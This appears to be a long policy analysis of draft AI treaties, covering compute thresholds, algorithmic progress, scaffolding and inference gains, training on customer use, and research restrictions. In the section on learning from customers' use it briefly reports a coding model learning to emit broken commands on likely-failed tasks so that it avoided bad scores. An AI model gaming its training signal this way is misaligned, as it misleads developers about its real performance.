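| Failed experiments | Each is a run with its own limit | Do not count if only people learn from them |

The largest gap in the draft is in the first row. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and its article on training has no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could save a model just below 10^22 FLOP, reload it and call further training a new run. A hundred such runs would bring the total to nearly 10^24 FLOP without anyone's approval. Inspectors might well treat this as evasion, but they would have to argue for that reading because the text doesn't settle it.

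European and Californian law avoid this by counting cumulatively. In the EU, the count begins with the large pre-training run and continues for as long as the provider develops the model. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. A treaty could copy this method, but for existing models it would have to start counting on the day it took effect. Otherwise any model that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP would be permanently over the limit, and nobody could legally fine-tune it. Cumulative counting would barely restrict the coding startup, which could repeat the fine-tuning run above more than 500 times before the total reached 10^22 FLOP.

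Counting training is harder when a model changes hands. A startup may download a model that other companies have already fine-tuned several times, with no record of how much training they did. The EU treats the startup separately from the original developer. The startup takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. If the startup can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

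The one-third rule allows far too much training for a ban. A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's post-training limit. The Commission prefers a relative limit because larger models need more compute per training token, and it wants to treat large and small models equally. A fixed limit restricts larger models more. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer can train a dense model of 30 billion parameters on 560 billion tokens, but one of 300 billion parameters on only 56 billion. This is probably an advantage for a treaty, since larger models tend to be more capable.

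Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because much of it goes to generating attempts rather than training on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer trains on every attempt, counting generation adds about a third to the total. If the developer keeps only the best attempts, it can add much more. In the Commission's example, a company generates 100 samples and trains on ten. Counting all the generated text, as the guidelines require, makes that company's total more than four times as large as counting the training alone.

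The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but does not make clear whether the compute used to generate the model's attempts counts. A lawyer could argue that generating them is part of the process that changes the parameters, or that it is ordinary inference. The inference argument would be more convincing if the company generated the text in a separate job a month before the update. A ban needs to count this compute, because reinforcement learning is now one of the main ways developers improve their models. Counting it would also help inspectors who estimate a run's compute from the hardware, since they would not have to separate generating text from updating parameters.

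The EU does not count publicly available synthetic data, since nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. That is sensible for a reporting rule, but under a ban a company could keep its total down by publishing its synthetic data before training on it.

If a treaty counted the teacher model's training against a distilled model, every student of an existing frontier model would be illegal from the start, but if it doesn't, a small run can reproduce much of what a very large one achieved. New York's legislature tried a compromise in its 2025 bill, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

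The EU's approach to failed experiments suits only the EU's purpose, which is to assess how risky a finished model is. An abandoned run contributes nothing to that model except what the engineers learned. A treaty meant to slow the improvement of training methods has to account for that learning. The obvious remedy is a yearly limit on each company's total training compute, but this would also put companies whose runs often crash at a disadvantage. The MIRI draft has no such limit and relies on its restrictions on research instead.

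Even with clear rules, the compute total is an estimate. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, which is harmless when the consequence is a report. A treaty would have to specify whether a developer who plans to use 9 × 10^23 FLOP but might use 1.2 × 10^24 is within the ceiling.

Rules also differ in whether numerical precision affects the total. The EU counts every operation equally. The MIRI draft converts operations to a 16-bit equivalent when that gives a higher figure, so an 8-bit operation still counts as one and a 32-bit operation counts as more than one. Under the draft, a developer could lower its total by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, but not by going below 16 bits.

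### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so it would fall 27-fold in three years. A model that took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed would then take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the run that needed two years on 16 unmonitored H100s would need 27 days.

The threefold figure is rounded from a 2024 estimate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes. Ho's group compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for pre-training halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Progress in image classification has been similar, with a halving time of nine months, so an imaging company would also get more from the same limit every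 year.

Some newer estimates are far higher. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. One reason for the spread may be that Ho's group looked only at pre-training, while broader measures of ability also include gains from better data and post-training. The table shows how each rate would affect a limit of 10^24 FLOP after three years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall over three years | FLOP for what once took 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s |
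|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6.3-fold | 250-fold | 4 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

The rate in the last row would be very unlikely to last three years, so the row is not a forecast. But a single year at that rate would bring a model from the draft's ceiling to just above the Monitored Threshold.

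There is also evidence that algorithmic progress would be slower under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested where the gains came from and could account for about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.25-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold over a decade that Ho's group estimated. Most of the gain it accounted for came from the switch to transformers, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The gains also depended heavily on scale. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in ten years, more slowly than hardware.

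If efficiency gains are smaller for smaller training runs, a treaty that keeps runs small would also slow the erosion of its limits. It is hard to say by how much, because 10^16 FLOP is a million times below even the Monitored Threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models by their estimated ability, did not have data on a wide enough range of training sizes to test the effect.

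Cheaper hardware is a smaller problem because it doesn't change what a given number of FLOP can produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which costs $500,000 today, would cost less than half that in three years. More hobbyists and small companies would then own enough to be subject to the cluster limit, unless the draft's restrictions on chip research slowed the trend.

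### Changing the figures

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test models trained within the compute limits to judge whether those limits still make sense. It would then propose new limits, which the United States or China could veto.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, made up at first of the American and Chinese governments, approved it.

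If somebody published a method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold, the Director-General could lower all the training limits to a tenth on the same day. If either government then withheld its approval, perhaps because its own companies stood to gain from the method, the old limits would return a month later. The veto protects each country against a technical body that tightens the rules unreasonably. But as training becomes more efficient, companies can train more capable models under the same limit, so a deadlock has the same effect as raising the limit.

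The treaty could reverse this by including annual reductions that would take effect unless both governments agreed to stop them. Cutting each limit by two-thirds a year would match the threefold estimate, and companies could plan for it. But progress may come in jumps. If one or two inventions produced most of a decade's gains, a steady reduction would be too strict in most years and too lenient when those inventions arrived, so the emergency power would still be necessary.

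Companies would also need a rule for training runs already under way when a limit is lowered. The draft's articles on training and on revising the limits don't contain one. Without it, a developer could get approval for a run and find halfway through that finishing it had become a crime.

Raising the limits would require both a political and a technical decision. Finke envisages gradual increases, each tied to a condition, and recommends starting with a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions. That would give companies at least one date to plan around, although some might use the period to prepare to expand as soon as it ended.

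### Whether the limits should be higher or lower

The case for higher limits is strongest for the smallest models. The Commission's eight small models are not plausible steps towards superintelligence, yet all would need approval from two governments. Raising the Monitored Threshold to 10^23 FLOP would clearly exempt only one of them. Exempting all eight would require a threshold of at least 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is not far below the point where the ban begins.

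A higher ceiling would help companies build new general models that could compete with the old ones, since the treaty would restrict the research that might otherwise let them catch up. Without it, customers would keep using models from before the treaty, whose knowledge would grow out of date except for what limited post-training could add. If progress at small scale is slow, a somewhat higher ceiling may also be less risky than Scher and colleagues fear.

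One argument for lower limits is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues judged 10^24 FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of August 2025. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, it would be about 4.3 times as efficient by December 2026, sixteen months later, and a treaty signed now would need a ceiling of roughly 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the same margin. Research by AI systems could speed up this progress, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2025.

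A limit that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high, which is a good reason to start low for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Governments can raise a low limit after a few years of harmless results, but they can't untrain a model that a high limit allowed. Barnett argues that it may be impossible to prove to a rival country that every copy of a dangerous model is gone, even if its owner has deleted them all.

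Training limits can be lowered only so far in practice. Lower limits do little unless the cluster limit falls too, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents. An unmonitored cluster of that size would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five months to perform 10^23. Inspectors would have to look for machines that fit in a single server cabinet, many of them owned by universities and small companies that are not doing prohibited training.

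## Product improvements that a compute limit does not catch

Lowering the training limits would not affect improvements that need little or no training. A company can get better results from a finished model by writing better software around it, running it longer on each task, fine-tuning it on better examples, or training it on data from customers' use. AI companies do all of this as ordinary product work, and any of it can make a general model more capable.

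*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains as published techniques such as tool use and picking the best of several answers. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The paper included no experiments of its own, and the models of that time are long obsolete. The newer studies below test current models directly, but they report benchmark scores, which are hard to convert into FLOP.

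### The draft's dividing line

The MIRI draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include post-training, data curation and data generation. The definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

This exclusion has less effect than it seems to, because the draft's article on restricted research never uses the defined phrase. That article lists improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which would not normally include a better prompt. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would also need to cover advances in the algorithms used for inference. The article's wording could therefore permit a startup to develop a better way to search through a model's possible answers, even though the commentary suggests the prohibition should cover such work.

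An earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (the "book draft") is clearer on this point. Its *Article II* has the same definition, and its *Article VIII* uses the defined phrase to describe restricted research, so the exclusion for prompting applies there. Drafters could restore that link or restrict inference research openly. Leaving the question to the commentary would give companies the least certainty.

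### Scaffolding and tools

Scaffolding usually works in a loop. It reads the model's output, runs any command in it, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats until the task is finished. Engineers can improve this loop without changing the model, for instance by adding a reliable tool for editing files. *Context Scaling* (2026) treats spending on memory, retrieval and tools as a separate way to scale AI, alongside training and inference.

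*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. One of its tests, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks in which a model must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 with a basic scaffold that offers little more than a command line, and 52.33 with Claude Code, a commercial product.

They then built their own scaffold from separate components to see which ones helped. Specialised helper agents, for jobs such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.91 points, and better file tools added 4.57. Compressing the history lowered the score by 4.86 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. The full scaffold scored 50.25 and used only 16% more prompt text than the basic one. To save money, the researchers allowed 300 steps per task instead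 of the usual 1,000, which may have favoured scaffolds that waste fewer steps.

The MIRI draft's training limits would not apply to any of this, however large the gain.

### More computation at inference

Many models can solve harder problems if they run for longer. They can reason through more steps, make several attempts, or test an answer and revise it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model had five attempts at every task, with and without feedback on whether its answers were correct. The limit for each attempt ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could submit many answers within an attempt.

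| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. A problem also counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, whereas a customer usually has to pick one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, so products that can check answers automatically are likely to benefit more.

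These runs use very little compute compared with training. Processing 10 million tokens with the coding startup's 30-billion-parameter model takes roughly 6 × 10^17 operations. Even if the draft counted inference, the startup could do this more than 16,000 times before reaching the Monitored Threshold.

The draft sets no limit on inference with existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running these models did not obviously seem enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. The technical body could restrict the speed or memory bandwidth of chips to help inspectors tell inference from training. This would make long runs slower and more expensive but would not prohibit them.

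### Distillation and better data

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model to answer many questions, then trains a weaker model on the answers. Suppose the coding startup collects 100,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each from a stronger model. Training its model on them takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 2% of the Monitored Threshold. Developers can also improve their data without a stronger model, by removing poor examples, paying experts to write good ones, or building practice tasks that software can score.

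Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built a competitive coding model by further training an open-weight one. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company trained Kimi K2.5 on a large set of code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its product. The result, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third on an index of coding agents.

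That result doesn't show how much the data contributed. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement over the previous version to a combination of more training, more complex practice tasks and new learning methods.

Training on better data changes a model's parameters, so the MIRI draft's training limits cover it, but those limits restrict computation, not data quality. Cursor hasn't disclosed the data it added, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its training would have stayed below the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. A new technique for selecting data might count as restricted research, but paying programmers to write better examples probably wouldn't, because that method is already widely known.

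### Learning from customers' use

Cursor also trains its model on customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns the customers' responses into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and deploys it.

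After this training, the earlier Composer 1.5's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the customer's code, in a comparison with live users. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but the company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Each update counts as a training run under the MIRI draft. Suppose the coding startup copied the method and trained its model on five billion tokens each time. One update would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the Monitored Threshold, and would need no permission. Updating every five hours for a year would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the ceiling for a new model and about 16 times the post-training limit. The draft has no rule for adding successive runs together, so the startup could argue that each one was legal.

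If the technical body treated the updates as a single run, the startup would need approval after a little over two days and would have trouble getting it. The draft requires developers to show inspectors all the training data before a run begins, but here customers produce the data during the run. The draft also allows only small, pre-approved changes to the procedure during a run, whereas Cursor had to change its scoring rules. At first it discarded examples with broken commands, and the model learned to produce broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score.

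### Whether the line holds for products that update themselves

The legal distinction between prompting a model with feedback and training on it is fairly clear. Saving a customer's corrections in a file and adding them to later prompts leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while training on the corrections changes them. The methods also differ technically, because a model does not retain an improvement that depends on feedback in its prompt once the feedback is gone (*Different Feedback, Different Updates*, 2026). But scaffolding can keep adding the feedback to later prompts, so a customer may not notice which method the company uses.

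Permitted methods can also replace restricted ones. *GEPA* (2025) tested software that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions based on its attempts at a task. The software beat a standard form of reinforcement learning on five of six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. On an instruction-following test, it scored 38.61% after 678 attempts, while reinforcement learning scored 35.88% after 24,000. Only the reinforcement learning would count as training under the draft. A company near its training limit would have a good reason to switch, although instructions tuned for one task may not help much with others.

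Some systems combine product improvement with training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between searching for better prompts and taking six steps of reinforcement learning. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service, offered through an ordinary chat API, that trains on a product's live conversations and loads the new parameters into the running model. A startup that only rents such a model would be supplying data to train it, perhaps without considering itself involved in training.

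Whether anyone has changed a model's parameters is still a clear dividing line, but a treaty can no longer assume that those changes stop once the model is in service. It would have to require companies to record every change to the parameters of a model that customers are using.

### Whether gains on a fixed model run out

Under a ban, companies would spend years improving the same base models. If those improvements can raise capabilities only so far, the draft treaty can safely leave many of them unrestricted.

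Scaffolding seems to matter less as models get better at routine work. Hu and colleagues report that on one test of software repair, a scaffold called OpenHands beat a basic one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models under three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%.

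Longer runs often bring diminishing returns as well. *Infrathon* (2026) examined 150 runs in which AI agents tried to speed up the software that AI systems run on. Among agents that had made progress by the halfway point, the median improvement in the second half was about 3%.

Results differ on harder, more open-ended work. In *Infrathon*, 33 runs improved by more than 10% in the second half. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently benefited from a complex scaffold on ProgramBench. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

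*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold made the most difference for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, which had a gap of 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and the gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The basic scaffold also had different web tools, so scaffold design may explain only part of the gap.

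Most of these studies compare models with one another, so they don't quite answer the drafter's question. A smaller gap between scaffolds on newer models does not show that engineers have got all they can out of older models. For a single model, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a set of software tasks, depending on the scaffold.

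A prompt or scaffold can probably only bring out what a model is already close to being able to do. Further training can add information the model never had, so it is harder to see where those gains would stop. Cursor built both Composer 2 and the substantially better Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which each improved model goes back into service and collects better experience for the next round of training. Nobody has yet shown how many rounds this loop can run before it stops helping.

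### What a drafter could do

The simplest option is to accept these gains. Startups could keep improving their products, and inspectors would not have to judge prompts and ordinary code. The technical body would still need to know how capable the old models were becoming. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test. But the draft lets the technical body require tests only of models trained or post-trained under the agreement. That power does not cover an older model with unchanged parameters and new scaffolding, so drafters should extend it.

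Another option is to cap the gains, though some sources of improvement are easier to cap than others. Scaffolding is ordinary software that any programmer can write, so a cap on it would be unenforceable. A cap on computation per task could easily be evaded by splitting one long job into several short ones. In *Infrathon*, on one class of task, the best of four short runs did about as well as one long run with the same total computing time, although long runs won nine of the 12 comparisons overall.

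A cumulative limit on each model's training looks more practical. If every update from customers' use counted towards the post-training limit, the coding startup could update its model every five hours for only about 23 days, unless it made the updates much smaller.

Drafters could also limit the models that companies start from. For new models, they could lower the training ceiling to leave room for later improvements. If they expected scaffolding and longer inference to improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, they would set the ceiling at 2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. For existing models, governments could permit only those on an approved list, which Barnett mentions as one way to control inference if dangerous models already exist. Enforcing the list would require monitoring even small clusters, because a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train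 can run on a few.

The best choice is probably to leave scaffolding unrestricted, count all of a model's training toward a single total, and set a lower ceiling for new models. This would put the strictest controls on further training, which has the least evidence that its gains run out. It would still depend on existing models remaining safe after years of improvements in scaffolding.

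## Deciding which research is prohibited, supervised or free

Compute limits control what a company runs on its chips, but a better training method would let people build more capable models within those limits, so research rules also control what the company's engineers may try to discover. Both the book draft and the MIRI draft restrict research in their Article VIII, and the wording of each article determines how much ordinary product engineering it covers.

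### Where the two drafts differ

The book draft, from the If Anyone Builds It website, is much broader.

| Subject | What the book draft restricts | What the MIRI draft restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use" | Improvements for general-purpose systems that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to develop them |
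| Training spread over many sites | All such methods, and any designed for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the compute limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| AI chips | Better manufacturing and faster or more efficient designs | The same |
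| Work on a single application | No exemption | Free if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The first row of the book draft covers work well outside frontier laboratories, because If Anyone Builds It defines frontier methods as "the broad set of methods used in AI development", including ways of choosing data. The company that marks tumours on scans would probably be doing restricted research if it found a better way to choose its training scans. Another article of the draft allows exceptions for very large medical training runs, so the company could get permission for a run above 10^24 FLOP and still not be free to improve the method it used.

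The clause on other kinds of AI is even broader. Read literally, it covers route-planning software built from hand-written rules. Scher and colleagues would restrict such approaches only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

The two drafts treat chips almost identically. More efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. A startup designing a cheaper chip for running old models would probably be doing restricted research under either draft, because the clause on chip design has no qualifier such as "significantly".

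### A company that makes models cheaper to run

A company that hosts open-weight models for other businesses and competes on price might write software that groups customers' requests so that its chips sit idle less. It might also store the models' parameters with fewer digits (quantisation), or design a new kind of network that needs less computation for each word.

The company's software for grouping requests, new form of quantisation and new network design all improve the efficiency of "deployment, or use", which the book draft restricts. But the draft's definition leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, so the software is exempt. The quantisation method does change the parameters and would probably fall under the clause, and the network design certainly would.

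Under the MIRI draft, the grouping software and the quantisation are probably free, because the clause is about the computation needed to develop a model and these methods only reduce the computation needed to run it. The new network design would fall under the clause if it dramatically reduced the computation needed for development.

Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between research on training models and research on running them, because a model in training generates many attempts at each task. In the European Commission's example of a company that generates 100 samples and trains on ten of them, generating the text takes about 77% of the computation. A technique that halved the computation for generating text would therefore cut the total for training by about 38%, even if its inventors only wanted to lower their customers' bills.

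### What the narrower text gives up

The MIRI draft doesn't specify how large a saving has to be to count as dramatic. An engineer who finds a way to save 20% of the computation in a training run would probably assume the work is legal. But ten such savings in a row would leave only 11% of the original computation. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because of this "fast grind" of small gains, but their clause may not cover these gains if the division that applies it judges each one separately.

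The commentary goes further than the clause and calls for prohibiting any work that could make training cheaper or models more capable, which is close to the book draft. A company that relied on the words "significantly" and "dramatically" in the clause could find officials following the commentary instead.

Drafters could replace the adverbs with a number, for example by requiring a company to report once its new methods together save more than 30% of training computation in a year. But the saving would be difficult to measure. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly at scale, and that some important ones show their full benefit only in large runs. A company might not know whether its research was restricted until it had finished the experiments.

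Improvements to training data are also hard to define. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated data a company may use, which models may produce it, or which subjects it may cover. A startup could follow rules like these without having to predict how the data would affect the model's abilities.

The book draft offers more certainty because it restricts nearly everything, but that is of little use to a startup that would need permission for routine engineering. The narrower text is better for most product companies, whose work would never come close to what it restricts. Companies that do their own research on training would need someone to tell them quickly what is allowed.

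### Supervised and prohibited research

Each draft creates a Research Controls division within the international agency, and the division sorts restricted research into two groups. Governments must monitor "controlled" research and make it available to the division for review. They must prevent "prohibited" research, which the book draft calls "banned".

Governments also must not assist or share prohibited research, for example by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues wrote this provision for projects that cross borders, such as a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

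Neither draft explains how the division should classify research, gives examples of each group, or says how to treat new work that hasn't been classified yet. The treatment of unclassified work would matter to a company every day, because an engineer can have an idea and test it on the same day. If such work counted as prohibited, the engineer might wait months for a ruling. A more practical rule would treat it as controlled unless its topic was on a short list of forbidden ones, such as decentralised training. The company could then continue while keeping records and, as Scher proposes for high-risk organisations, registering its research plans in advance.

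The articles on research also set no baseline date for judging whether a method is an "improvement". Teaching students a training method that was in textbooks before the agreement is presumably legal, but the text should make this explicit.

The MIRI draft adds a technique whitelist, which the book draft lacks. Training runs above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on this list. If the tumour-marking company invented a new way to handle blurry scans, it could develop the method in small runs without approval, but it could not use it in a medium-sized run until the technical body added it to the list. The list gives companies some certainty about which methods are acceptable.

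### Exemptions for specific applications

Research on a specific application is free under the MIRI draft as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The draft encourages such work in areas such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want to refine it to clearly exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

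The draft also lists "scientific discovery" and "industrial automation" as examples. A model that predicts the properties of alloys is clearly specific. But a company could also use "scientific discovery" to describe a system that reads papers, forms hypotheses and writes its own experimental code, which would be about as general as any system that exists. The condition on general capabilities should exclude it. Drafters could prevent companies from making this claim by naming narrower fields.

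A separate exemption covers training runs. For purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, the technical body may authorise runs larger than 10^24 FLOP under its oversight. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it may grant a presumption of approval. The agency's Director-General decides which other activities are safe enough to qualify, and either the United States or China can veto the decision.

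Article IV of the book draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers similar exceptions but requires a two-thirds vote of the governing council. The draft also automatically approves ordinary runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline repeatedly. The MIRI draft dropped that rule and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A small medical company would probably prefer having the deadline, even if the agency could extend it.

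Large exempt runs carry some risk because methods developed for a narrow purpose can be useful beyond it. For example, a self-driving company might train a model only on road footage to predict what its cameras will see next, and find a better way to predict video that could also improve general models. The whitelist appears to apply to exempt runs too, which would reduce this risk. The company could build a much larger driving model, but only with methods the technical body had already approved.

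### Telling general research from narrow research

Soon after MIRI published its draft, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, summarised its article on research as setting up a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and then bans it. He had no better idea, but he wanted a category that would cover most or all such research and still be politically acceptable. He listed several possible tests, which he called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones.

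The table tries five of them on a model that predicts how proteins bind to each other and on a general language model.

| Test | Protein model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer declares one specific task | Passes | Fails, because predicting text is too broad |
| The system depends on knowledge of its field | Passes if it relies on built-in biology | Fails |
| The system does not work well when copied to another field | Depends on what the tester copies | Fails |
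| A red team cannot use it for certain listed tasks | Passes, unless the list includes designing toxins | Fails if it is capable enough |
| The reasons for the research are specific to the field | Passes | Fails, if the developer is honest |

A rule based on the declared task is the easiest to check, because an inspector can compare the task with the training data before a run starts. But it would have missed the transformer, one of the field's most important inventions, which first appeared in a 2017 paper on a fairly specific task, machine translation. A company could also declare that its task was reviewing contracts and then train on most of the text on the internet, so the rule would need to limit the data as well.

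Benson-Tilsen suggested using lesion experiments, in which researchers remove part of a system and see what stops working, to show that the system depends on knowledge of its field. If the protein model has built-in information about molecular shapes and stops working without it, that is good evidence that the design is narrow. However, some protein models learn from raw sequences with very little built-in biology, and these would fail the test even though they can only analyse proteins. A medical chatbot could pass the test without being narrow. Its developer could remove the medical texts and show that its medical scores collapsed, while leaving a capable general model in place. Inspectors would have to check what still worked after the removal.

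Copying a system to another field is the test that comes closest to what the treaty is trying to prevent, the discovery of methods that improve AI in general. The result depends on whether the tester copies the finished model or the code that trained it. A finished protein model is useless for writing English, but its training code might work quite well on English text if it uses a transformer. The fairest version would test only what the company had added. A new way to represent molecular shapes would do nothing for a language model, while a faster training procedure might help every kind of model.

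Inspectors could often run this comparison with little compute. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had made around half of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Small tests would still miss methods that help only at scale. Also, an inspector who finds that a protein method improves language models has just made a prohibited discovery. The MIRI draft requires each government to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and inspectors could run the tests under the same protection.

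Red teams, which try to make a system do forbidden things, can judge a finished product reasonably well but not a piece of research. A researcher can test an excellent new training method on a tiny model that can do almost nothing. The red team would pass the model, and someone could then use the method to train a much larger one.

Regulators can easily ask applicants for the reasons behind a design before any experiment. A protein researcher might explain that a new design reflects how molecules fold, while a researcher who says that it "learns faster on any sequence" has described general research. Applicants would soon learn which phrases to use, but prosecutors could compare a false statement with the company's internal messages.

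In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, had already defended judging people's purposes, though he admitted that he knew "roughly nothing" about policy. He pointed out that courts decide what a killer intended in a murder trial, and that the authorities would presumably stop a company founded to build a nuclear bomb even if its staff had only done theory on a whiteboard. These comparisons are more useful for deliberate violations than for accidental discoveries. Benson-Tilsen also thought that an imperfect ban would still slow research, because scientists generally want to do work they can publish.

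Benson-Tilsen suggested a further rule against searching "very algorithmically rich spaces". Training a neural network is a search for settings that solve a problem, and a large network can represent a huge variety of procedures. The rule would therefore depend on where the limit on richness is set, and it could easily prohibit the protein model along with the language model.

The most workable approach is probably to ask companies to declare their task and reasons, which every company could do in advance, and to use a copying test for doubtful cases. This would leave most application companies alone and spare the division from testing everything.

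MIRI's team has not chosen among these tests. One of the draft's authors told Benson-Tilsen that they "don't have good answers" about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on the question. Scher's June 2026 paper describes 28 ways to check compliance but treats which research to restrict as outside its scope. The posts that MIRI's governance team listed up to September 2026 are mostly about chips, compute limits and verification, and none of their titles is about where to draw the research boundary.

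### Who would rule on hard cases

Until someone writes a better rule, companies would depend on the Research Controls division, which would have a representative from every country in the agreement. Researchers and companies could ask the division what the rules mean and request changes to them. Article VIII doesn't set a deadline for answers, provide for appeals, or require the division to publish its rulings. A startup might therefore wait indefinitely, or be refused without knowing that a competitor had received permission for the same work.

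Publishing every ruling in full would be risky, since explaining in detail why a method is dangerous would also reveal that it works. The division could publish the rule it applied and withhold the technical details.

Scher and colleagues compare the division to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides day to day what counts as a nuclear secret. Unlike that agency's decisions, changes to the research boundary could be vetoed by the United States or China.

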